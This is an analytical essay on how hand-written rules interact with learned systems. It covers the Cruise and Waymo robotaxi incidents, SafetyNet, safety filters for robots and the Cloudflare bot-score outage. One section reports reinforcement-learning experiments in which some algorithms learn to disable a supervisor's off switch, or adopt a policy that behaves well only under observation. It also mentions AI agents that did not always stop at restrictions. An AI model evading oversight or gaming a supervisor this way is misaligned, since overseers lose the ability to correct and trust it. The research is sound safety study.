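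Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. She landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and Exponent calculated that the software would have had to command braking by then to avoid hitting her. Koopman concludes from this that stopping in time was physically possible. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Both readings fit the calculation, which leaves no time for a reaction. The software took about half a second to command braking, and an earlier command could have reduced the force of the impact.

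Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph as it approached the crosswalk, while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. It did so because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. The prediction was correct, but the higher speed left less room for anything unexpected. The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan were also consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility.

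The dragging is a separate matter, because the car had first come to a complete stop, though for only 0.05 seconds. Remote staff in Arizona connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to Cruise's notes, one of them saw the pedestrian flung onto the hood and heard bumps. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for their help, and that no car should move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is known. He suggests that public anger about stranded robotaxis may have led Cruise to favour moving again quickly, although the published reports contain no evidence about the designers' reasons.

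The argument for waiting is that driving off with a person under the car is far worse than blocking a lane. Suppose it is 100,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for a minute. If a minute's wait would reveal the person, moving at once is justified only when the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 100,000. A position estimate from partly blocked sensors, moments after the software had lost track of a pedestrian, could not give that much certainty.

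### The recall

Cruise filed recall 23E-086 in November 2023. The recall covered all 950 units of its driverless software and fixed the problem with an update to the collision subsystem. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have stayed still on October 2. The company installed the update on test cars with human supervisors and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before returning that fleet to service.

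The recall report does not describe what the update changed. Cruise could have improved the estimate of where an impact occurred, or it could have changed the rule so that the car stays stopped after any contact with a possible pedestrian. Either change could have prevented the dragging, but only the second would protect people even when the estimated location is wrong. Like Uber after the Tempe crash, Cruise reported only the result of the update as a whole.

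Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven more than five million miles by the time of the crash. At the estimated rate, five million miles would produce 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions on average, so ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the fault. Cruise made this estimate after the crash by reviewing past driving data and running simulations. It could have done the same beforehand if its engineers had thought of a pedestrian lying in front of the car.

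Collisions with pedestrians were also too rare to test the rule on the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, but only five collisions. The agency closed its investigation in January 2025, noting that Cruise had gone out of business and none of its software was still in use on public roads.

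### The Waymo blackout

Waymo's cars did wait for remote staff, though in a different situation. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a "confirmation check" from a person. Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that a car stays where it is until remote staff answer, which they usually do promptly.

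This worked without notable trouble for several hours after Waymo detected the first dark signals around noon. Around 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars remained stopped at intersections. Waymo has not explained why the rise came at that hour. The sun had just set, which may have made unlit intersections harder to interpret, and a company manager said the cars were also encountering more dark signals by evening. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in areas that had power.

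Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them spent time in the affected area, where they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. Not all the stops happened at dark signals, but even if each had happened during a separate crossing of a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no such stop. An engineer who measured only the share of successful crossings could have concluded that the cars were performing reasonably well.

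*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six during all of the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency-services hotline 31 times and spent much of the time on hold, including during one 53-minute call. The agency warns that its records are incomplete and that harm from the stalled cars is hard to separate from harm from the outage.

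Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Stopping new trips could not clear the streets immediately, because cars already out still had to pass dark traffic signals to reach a depot or parking place.

### Why a check can work for one car and fail for a fleet

In this invented example, a fleet of 800 cars has enough remote staff to answer 20 requests a minute, and each answer takes one minute. On a normal day each car makes one request every four hours, so the fleet makes about 3.3 a minute, a sixth of what the staff can handle. If the cars make their requests independently, the chance of more than 20 in the same minute is below one in ten billion.

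Now the power fails, and each car makes a request after every 20 minutes of driving. One car on its own would still drive for 20 minutes, wait one minute and continue. But 800 moving cars make 40 requests a minute, twice what the staff can answer, so a queue forms. The queue stops growing only because waiting cars make no new requests.

The final delay follows from a simple balance. Let N be the number of cars, Z the minutes of driving between requests, R the delay for each request, and c the number of requests that the staff can answer per minute. Each car makes one request every Z + R minutes, so the fleet makes N / (Z + R) requests per minute. In an overloaded system this number settles at c, which gives

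R = N / c − Z.

With 800 cars, R = 800 / 20 − 20 = 20 minutes. At any moment, half the fleet is standing still.

| Cars in the blackout | Requests answered per minute | Delay per request | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 minute | 5 |
| 400 | 19 | 1 minute | 19 |
| 800 | 20 | 20 minutes | 400 |
| 1,600 | 20 | 60 minutes | 1,200 |

Up to about 420 cars, the delay stays near one minute. Beyond that, only 400 cars are moving at a time, and every additional car adds one to the number standing still. A company that tested its check in a blackout with 100 cars, and again with 400, would see no problem. The real situation is worse than the example, which leaves out random bunching of requests and the traffic jams that stationary cars cause.

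Waymo's history resembles the upper half of the table. The company said it had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The rule may have stayed the same while the fleet grew, so that a level of caution that was once almost harmless became disruptive.

In this example, modest changes can also have large effects. If each car made a request every 40 minutes instead of every 20, the delay for 800 cars would fall from 20 minutes to about one minute. Doubling the staff would have the same effect. Ten minutes after the overload starts, about 160 cars would already be waiting, so reacting early also helps.

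The extent to which the software was to blame is debatable. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Having too few staff for the number of requests is a management problem, but the rule that a car must wait was part of the software. In its account, Waymo did not mention a time limit after which a car would treat the intersection as an ordinary four-way stop or look for a place to park.

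*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary by the legal scholar Smith, suggests that poor handling of the queue may have lengthened the delays. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Smith also wants J3016, the SAE standard that defines the levels of automation, to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, which a level 4 car must be able to reach without a person's help. If a car simply pauses in a lane where a human driver would not, Smith writes, it arguably belongs at level 3, where the system may rely on a person to take over.

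### Waymo's changes and later events in 2026

Waymo made two changes to address the backlog. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can react sooner. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more information and reduces their requests. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city officials that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also said it had given hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

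The blackout marking makes the cars less cautious at dark signals, and the checks presumably prevented some mistakes. Waymo has not published how often remote staff told a car not to go. Without that figure, outsiders cannot judge how much safety the company gave up to shorten delays.

Regulators and city officials struggled to get basic numbers from Waymo. In January, the company declined to tell the utilities commission how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the figure three weeks later. At a city hearing on March 2, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reported. But it would not give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.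 The city would be able to use those two figures to estimate delays in another outage.

SFMTA asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. In August, the commission approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). Waymo said it would expand gradually.

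Other events have since stopped several cars at once. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge over the Fourth of July holiday and blocked traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November after a storm, when several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Neither report mentions a backlog of requests to remote staff, so these events are not evidence that the December problem recurred. But empty batteries and floods can also disable many cars at once, and a system that marks blackouts would not have helped with either.

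### How the two failures differ

Cruise's system mislabeled a frontal impact as a side impact, and its rule then made the car pull over, as the designers intended for side impacts. A test with a single car could reveal this fault if it included a person lying close to the bumper. Waymo's rule worked as intended in each car, so even a perfect set of single-car tests would have missed the problem. The rule depended on requests for help being rare and independent, but the blackout caused many cars to request help at once.

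The remedies also conflict, because Cruise's car should have waited and Waymo's cars waited too long. A rule that sends every doubtful case to a person would have protected the pedestrian in 2023, but in a large fleet it would cause more delays like those in 2025. One car waiting at a dark signal usually does little harm, though the harm grows with the number of cars, whereas moving with a person underneath is a disaster even once. A company can therefore reasonably require a human check after a collision and let its cars pass dark signals without one.

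### What the companies have not disclosed

Neither company has fully disclosed which parts of its system were learned and which were hand-written. For Cruise, Exponent clearly identifies only one component as learned, the model that predicted how other road users would move, and that model had no documented role in the choice to pull over. The software that recognised and tracked the pedestrian probably included learned models, but most of its description is redacted in the published report, as are the tables in the section on collision responses. The choice between stopping and pulling over looks like a hand-written rule because it combined a few categories to select a fixed manoeuvre, though Exponent does not state that a person wrote it. The report also does not identify who or what produced the error in the map.

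Waymo has disclosed even less, and has not publicly explained how its cars recognise a dark signal or what makes them request a check. Axios wrote that the company had programmed the cars to request checks at dark signals, which suggests a hand-written rule. But the cars crossed many dark signals without a check, so something must determine when they need one. It could be a fixed list of conditions or a threshold on a learned model's confidence. If it is a threshold, a new version of the model could raise or lower the number of requests in the next blackout even if nobody changed the rule.

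## Experiments with overrides on learned controllers

Outsiders cannot rerun Uber's, Cruise's or Waymo's software with one part changed. Researchers who build a whole controller can train and run it with and without an override. Their results depend heavily on when they introduce the override. If they add it after training, the learned controller stays the same, and the override only changes which of its actions reach the machine. If the override is active during training, the controller learns from the results of corrected actions, which may change how it behaves.

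### SafetyNet: rules added to a finished planner

In *SafetyNet* (2021), Vitelli, Chang and colleagues at Woven Planet, a Toyota company, combined a learned driving planner with hand-written checks. The planner was a neural network trained to imitate 300 hours of expert human driving. It received the positions of nearby road users, a detailed map, the state of the traffic lights and the intended route, and it produced a path for the next few seconds, with a speed at each step.

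Before the car followed a path, a rule-based "fallback layer" checked it in three ways:

- **Physical limits:** Acceleration, jerk, curvature and steering changes had to stay within fixed bounds. The team derived these from tests with a real car and usually tightened them for comfort.
- **Traffic law:** The path could not run a stop sign or a red light, violate another road user's right of way, or leave the drivable surface.
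- **Collisions:** The path could not overlap with the predicted positions of other road users, and it had to keep a minimum distance and time gap.

The car followed the planner's path whenever that path passed every check. Otherwise, the layer generated simple alternatives that followed the lane while holding a speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It ran the same checks on these alternatives and, from those that passed, chose the one closest to the planner's path. A separate in-house module predicted the movements of other road users, and the paper does not specify whether that module was learned.

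The team tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of recorded driving held out from training. Other road users stayed on their recorded routes but could adjust their speed to avoid a crash. Coming within 5 cm of a road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road counted as a collision.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | Planner with rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
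| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 | +30% |

The car counted as passive when it was driving at least 5 m/s slower than the human driver in the recording and had fallen behind. The rules prevented about 87 collisions per 1,000 miles and added 63 episodes of excessive caution, which is a good trade. They also made harsh braking much rarer, even though their alternatives included emergency stops. These improvements required no retraining and are strong evidence that hand-written rules can make a learned system safer.

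Vitelli and colleagues also trained planners on 5, 50 and 150 hours of driving. Without the rules, planners with less than 50 hours of training crashed much more often, and some left the route or never moved. With the rules, collisions were close to zero regardless of the amount of training. The rules prevented more collisions for weak planners than for strong ones, which is a beneficial rule–model interaction. The team concluded that developers could safely deploy even immature planners this way. However, the whole system's collision rate is a poor measure of the planner's own performance. Developers could miss a planner that was getting worse unless they also recorded how often the rules took over.

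The rules set no limit on how close the car could drive to the edge of its lane. In one simulated scene, the planner took the car close to the dividing line on a path that had passed the checks. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback path could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it because the car was already too close to the line. A layer that checks one plan at a time can approve a plan that leaves no good alternative a moment later.

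The team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with human safety drivers. The car merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked cars, and the rules were in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The paper does not report how often the safety drivers intervened. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a 150-mile drive would average 0.7 collisions and have about an even chance of having none. The road test shows that the combination works in real traffic, but the evidence for the 95% reduction comes from simulation.

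The planner did not learn when the rules overruled it. Its errors included sometimes cutting corners and treating large vehicles, such as buses, as car-sized. The rules blocked the resulting paths each time, but only retraining could stop the planner from proposing them.

### Reinforcement learning when actions can change

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, such as a robot's position, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, the sum of all rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. Many algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, and then favour the action with the highest value. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision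 process, assumes the agent's chosen action is the one carried out.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) drops this assumption. Its modified-action Markov decision process has six parts, (S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ). S and A are the possible states and actions, P_S gives the probability of each next state, R is the reward, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The new part is P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without an override, this equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy gives to the action.

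An action mask is a simple example. It removes forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z for allowed actions, and 0 for forbidden ones,

where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to allowed actions. If a policy chooses left with probability 0.5, right with 0.3 and forward with 0.2, and the mask forbids left, the system goes right with probability 0.6 and forward with 0.4. The same definition covers a human supervisor who interrupts a robot, or a damaged motor that sometimes fails to obey.

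### Why some algorithms ignore an override

Suppose a robot can take a short route or a detour to its goal. The short route passes a gate, where the robot can go on and earn 10 or stop and earn 0. A supervisor stops it at the gate half the time, turning "go" into "stop". The detour passes a button that turns the supervisor's switch off, and the extra steps reduce the reward to 8. The designers want the robot to take the short route and accept being stopped. (The numbers are invented, and later rewards count in full.)

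The Q-learning algorithm credits each reward to the action that was executed. It records "stop, 0" when the supervisor intervenes and "go, 10" otherwise, so it learns Q(gate, go) = 10 and Q(gate, stop) = 0. To value the short route, it assumes the robot will take the best action at the gate, which gives max(10, 0) = 10. This is more than 8, so the robot takes the short route, even though it earns only 5 there on average. The interruptions don't affect its choice.

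Sarsa, a related algorithm, values a state by the next action instead of the best one. When actions can be changed, "empirical" Sarsa uses the executed action, so it values the gate at ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The detour is worth more, so the robot learns to disable the switch. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the action the policy would have taken, so it values the gate at 10 and behaves like Q-learning. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, also settle on the detour, because it yields 8 and the gate yields 5 on average.

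In general, Q-learning updates its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

R + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all actions a′. P_A does not appear in this formula. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning therefore converges to the best policy for a world without the override, provided that the system keeps executing every action in every state. A rule that always blocks an action violates this condition, because the algorithm never observes what the action would have led to.

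The result also depends on which action the training program records. If it stores the intended action instead of the executed one, "go" at the gate earns 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so Q(gate, go) falls to 5 and Q-learning also learns to take the detour. The supervisor's rule and the learning algorithm are the same in both versions, so this small difference in recording determines whether the robot leaves its off switch alone.

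### What the algorithms learned

Langlois and Everitt tested Q-learning, both versions of Sarsa and the evolution strategy UH-CMA-ES. Two of their three tests were small grid worlds adapted from earlier work by Jan Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first pressed a button. In the other, a bottle of whisky stood on the direct path. Drinking it earned a small reward, but afterwards the system replaced 90% of the agent's actions with random ones, which made the goal harder to reach.

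| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Designers would want "no" in both columns, but no algorithm achieved this. An agent that ignores changes to its actions accepts interruption but also fails to protect itself from damage. Langlois and Everitt point out that a developer can get an agent that accepts interruption and still protects itself by treating the two cases differently in training. The developer can treat the whisky's effect as part of the environment and record the action the agent intended, while treating the supervisor's interruption as a change to the action.

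For these two tests, the paper's main text reports 15 training runs per algorithm and 100 million steps, but its appendix reports 10 runs of 10 million steps. According to the appendix, all final policies of the same algorithm agreed. However, some virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth between strategies in the off-switch world, which the paper attributes to a fixed learning rate.

In the third test, an agent could choose to do a task in reality or in simulation, and 10% of the time it got the other one. The reward had a deliberate flaw. In reality, doing the task properly earned 2 and exploiting the flaw earned 3, while in simulation the rewards were 0 and 1. Whenever the agent reached the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation and aborted the real task, for a reward of −3, if the policy exploited the flaw. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its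 runs. The last column below follows from the rewards and the 10% chance of getting the other task.

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Does the task properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

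An honest agent would have averaged a reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more reward because its policy behaved well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because these algorithms' failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

These worlds have only a few states, and all the algorithms except the evolution strategy stored their estimates in a table. The proofs also assume tables. Large neural networks only approximate these values, so the results explain a mechanism but do not predict what any particular commercial system will do. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its AI agents did not always stop when they met restrictions in evaluations and internal use.

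*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) later corrected the diagram used to describe the agent's incentives. The original could suggest that the agent sees how its action has changed before it decides. In the corrected version, the agent sees only the state, and the override influences its policy through training. The correction does not affect the experiments. Kenton and colleagues also observe that a training process adapts when its circumstances change, whereas a finished policy with frozen parameters generally does not. SafetyNet's planner could not adapt to its checks because its training had ended. If a company later retrained such a planner on driving recorded with the checks on, the planner could adapt to them.

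### Does a controller come to depend on its filter?

Recent research on robots mostly uses safety filters, which check each proposed action and change it only when needed to keep the system safe. Shields do much the same, but engineers usually derive them from a simplified model with a finite number of states.

Many filters use a control barrier function. Let h be a robot's distance from an obstacle minus a required margin. The filter demands that

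dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a constant that a designer chooses. With α = 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from the margin may approach at up to 2 m/s, and a robot half a metre away at up to 0.5 m/s. At the margin it may not approach at all. If the controller proposes a higher speed, the filter substitutes the closest permitted action.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained controllers to fly a simulated quadrotor drone along a figure-eight, some with a safety filter and some without, then tested each controller both with and without the filter. The filter simulated the next moments of flight to check that the drone could continue safely. They scored how closely the drone followed the path, up to a maximum of 250.

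| | Tested without filter | Tested with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without filter | 222.1 | 200.2 |
| Trained with filter | 31.2 | 214.1 |

Adding the filter lowered the first controller's score by 21.9 points and raised the second's by 182.9, so the interaction is 204.8 points, which is most of the scale. The second controller outperformed the first with the filter but was almost useless without it.

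The filter may not account for the whole difference. The second controller's training also included a penalty for every correction and a rule that each practice flight start from a safe state. The penalty had a large effect. At a tenth of the weight used in the table, the score without the filter was only 11.2. At ten times the weight, the average score was 210.7 with or without the filter, although results without it varied widely. At a hundred times the weight, the average was 202.4 with the filter and 202.3 without it. A strong penalty therefore removed the average score's dependence on the filter, but it lowered the score with the filter on by up to 12 points. Every controller still broke some safety limits once the filter was removed, including those whose average score barely changed.

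*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses one reason this dependence can develop, which it calls action aliasing. Suppose a filter caps a robot's speed at 5. Proposals of 6 and 60 both result in a speed of 5 and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the less dangerous one. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction makes 60 score worse than 6. In tests on four control tasks, such penalties clearly helped one algorithm balance a pendulum and stabilise a quadrotor, but slightly worsened its results on a navigation task where the best route ran right beside obstacles. Too large a penalty also harmed performance on the pendulum.

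In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles while a filter prevented collisions. They then removed the filter and tested the policies on 300 episodes, and again with 16 robots and two obstacles.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
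|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm (soft actor-critic) | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| Executed actions plus lessons from the filter | 0% | 7.0% |

In the three-robot test, the standard algorithm had the worst collision rate but brought every robot to its goal, so it would have ranked first on arrivals alone.

All three rows used the same filter, so its presence in training cannot explain the difference between 98.3% and 8.0%. As in the gate example, it matters which actions are recorded for learning. The standard algorithm learned the value of the actions it had proposed, including unsafe ones that the filter had made harmless. The second method learned only from the corrected actions that the robots had carried out. Measuring how much of the 98.3% the filter caused would also require a standard learner trained without a filter.

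Even the second method failed completely with 16 robots. The filter had kept the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contained few examples of how to escape from them. Gadipudi and colleagues added such examples by "distillation". They generated artificial situations in which robots were about to collide, so that no robot had to enter them during training, used the filter to compute the correct action in each, and trained the policy to imitate those actions. The policies also worked on small real drones, which reached their goals without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

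Other researchers intend to keep the filter and treat adaptation to it as an advantage. *FAITH* (2026) presents a method for robots with many moving parts that trains the policy through the filter so that the policy can adapt to interventions. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which covers robots in competitive games, the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid needless overrides. The paper calls using the same filter in training and deployment critical. Both methods use a filter that is partly or wholly learned, so retraining it could disturb the policy just as editing a hand-written filter could.

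### Does a filter cost performance?

In theory, a safety filter need not reduce a learned controller's performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one that replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action. An action is safe if it keeps the system in states from which it can always avoid failure.

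A policy that uses only safe actions passes through the perfect filter unchanged, so an agent training under the filter can still use it. Whatever the agent proposes, the filtered result is safe. The best behaviour under the filter is therefore as good as the best safe behaviour. Oh et al. proved that a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges under the filter, and that the policy it finds loses nothing in the long run if the same filter stays on. In their experiments on a standard set of simulated safety tasks, filtered agents matched or exceeded unfiltered ones and broke no safety limits during training.

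The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, which may get less reward than an unsafe one. It also assumes that the filter never blocks a safe action. Real filters rely on imperfect models and add safety margins, so they usually block some safe actions. The guarantee doesn't cover a controller trained without the filter, or a filter that engineers change after training.

The drone results fit this account. Part of the drop from 222.1 to 200.2 was unavoidable, because the filter's position limits were slightly smaller than the figure-eight and the drone could not reach its outer edges without breaking them. But the controller trained with the filter scored 214.1 under the same limits, so most of the loss came from a poor match between controller and filter. A controller trained without the filter but with a moderate penalty for breaking the limits also recovered much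 of the loss, scoring 210.3 with the filter on. On a real drone with the filter on, the controller trained with the filter scored 316.1 out of 375, and the one trained without it scored 263.5. A controller trained without the filter but with a penalty scored 311.7. Much of the benefit of training with a filter may therefore come from teaching the controller where the limits are, which a penalty can also do.

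Filters also take computing time. Training steps in the drone simulation took about five times as long with the filter, although the controller needed fewer of them. In Gadipudi and colleagues' system, the filter has to consider every pair of robots. For 20 robots it needed 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, while each robot's own policy needed 0.6 milliseconds. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to remove a filter after training, but an unprepared controller handles that change worst.

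## Cloudflare, November 2025: a feature limit and customers' blocking rules

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, maintains a learned model that detects automated requests. Its customers write many of the rules that act on the model's results, whereas in the robot experiments one team built both the learned controller and the filter. On November 18, 2025, a faulty input file for the model led to the company's worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare was then running two versions of its proxy, the software that handles traffic. The newer version crashed and returned error pages. The older one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers' rules against bots began to block people.

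### How the scores and the rules work

A bot is a program that sends requests to websites automatically. Search engines use bots to index pages, and attackers use them to copy content or try stolen passwords. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes how the company rates requests from 1 (almost certainly from a bot) to 99 (almost certainly from a person). Low scores are therefore suspicious, unlike in a bank's fraud scoring, where high scores are.

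Several detection engines produce the scores. One compares requests with a database of known malicious fingerprints and gives clear matches a score of 1. A learned model produces most of the scores from 2 to 99. It uses features of a request, such as its headers and signals from the browser, to estimate the probability that the sender is human, then converts that probability into a score. A "feature file" lists the features the model uses. In November 2025, Cloudflare generated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so the model could keep up with new kinds of attack.

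Customers decide what happens at each score. Before the outage, Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* suggested a rule that blocks every request scoring below 30, except from a list of known good bots. Customers can choose another threshold or have Cloudflare "challenge" doubtful visitors, which lets humans through after a check. They can also use the score in their own programs.

### From a database permission to a crash

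Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, gave the company's account the same day. Prince is Cloudflare's chief executive.

Cloudflare generated the feature file with a database query that listed all the columns of a certain table without specifying which database to look in. The two relevant databases were "default" and "r0", which held the underlying data. Until that day, the query returned only the columns listed in default, so each feature appeared once. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began giving database users explicit access to r0, as part of work to make permissions more precise and keep one user's bad query from affecting others. The query then returned columns from both databases, so the feature file contained duplicates.

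The bot-management code on the newer proxy accepted at most 200 features. It reserved memory for them in advance to run faster, and the limit kept memory use bounded. The model used about 60 features, so the limit seemed generous. When the oversized file arrived, the limit check returned an error that the code did not handle, so the code stopped and visitors saw error pages.

Prince writes that the file doubled in size and that the bad version had more than 200 features, but doubling 60 gives only 120. He also writes that the query returned more than twice as many rows, but gives no exact count. Perhaps the file already had over 100 rows, some of which the model did not use, or perhaps r0 contributed more than one duplicate per feature.

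| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors appear on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two internal services to the older proxy |
| 13:37 | Engineers, now confident that the feature file is the trigger, work on restoring an earlier version |
| 14:24 | Cloudflare stops producing new feature files |
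| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services work again |

The fault was hard to diagnose because it came and went. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, describes how the same test of a site could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Cloudflare's team at first suspected an attack, and the suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down as well.

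Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends explicit limits like this one, because exceeding them tends to produce clearer error messages than running out of memory. The message in this case identified the kind of call that had failed, but more than two hours passed between the first errors and the decision to focus on the file.

### A score of zero on the older proxy

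The older proxy received the same bad files but returned no errors. According to Prince, it gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots "would have seen large numbers of false positives". Customers who did not use the score in their rules noticed nothing. Prince does not explain where the zero came from. Someone may have chosen it as a default, or it may be the value the field holds when no program sets it.

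Cloudflare's *Bot signals* already listed a score of zero, which is outside the scale of 1 to 99, as "Not computed" before the outage. Cloudflare's *Bot Management skips* gives the usual reasons for a missing score, such as requests to Cloudflare's internal services or to purge stored copies of pages. The company's current documentation adds that a zero does not mean a request is safe or human.

Programmers call such a value a sentinel, a number reserved to signal that no real value exists. Sentinels are common, but a comparison such as "below 30" treats them like any other number. This one, 0, is also next to 1, the score that most strongly indicates a bot. If the scale had run the other way, from 1 for a person to 99 for a bot, the same default would have let everyone in.

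Seemingly trivial details of a rule therefore determined what happened to a site. Suppose a site on the older proxy receives 1,000 requests, 900 from people and 100 from bots. (The numbers are invented.)

| Customer's rule | People blocked, normal scores | People blocked, all scores zero | Bots blocked, all scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block scores below 30 | 9 | 900 | 100 |
| Block scores below 2 | 1 | 900 | 100 |
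| Block scores of exactly 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rules are identical for every score from 1 to 99, so no test with valid scores could tell them apart. When the scores are zero, one rule blocks everybody and the other lets every bot in. Before the outage, Cloudflare's suggestions included both "below 30" and, for traffic from mobile apps, "below 2". In an April 2026 version of its guidance, Cloudflare recommends blocking scores of 1 and challenging scores from 2 to 29. A zero matches neither rule. Cloudflare still suggests there that customers block everything below 30 on pages meant for browsers.

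Cloudflare has not published how many visitors these rules blocked. The older proxy still carried much of its traffic. When another fault hit that proxy on December 5, the affected customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, according to Cloudflare (2025), and the fault affected only customers who also used a particular set of standard rules. The older proxy probably carried at least as large a share in November, because customers were moving to the newer one. But only sites that paid for bot management and acted on low scores would have blocked people by mistake.

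The wrongful blocks were also harder to see than the crash. Prince's graph of the outage counts responses with 5xx codes, which signal server failures. A site that refuses a visitor normally returns a 403 code, as ThousandEyes recorded for a challenged request on an ordinary day. A monitor that counts only 5xx errors would therefore not detect a site blocking every visitor. The trouble with bot scores also continued after the good file went out. An hour and a half later, at 16:04, Cloudflare (2025) warned on its status page that scores would be "impacted intermittently" during the recovery.

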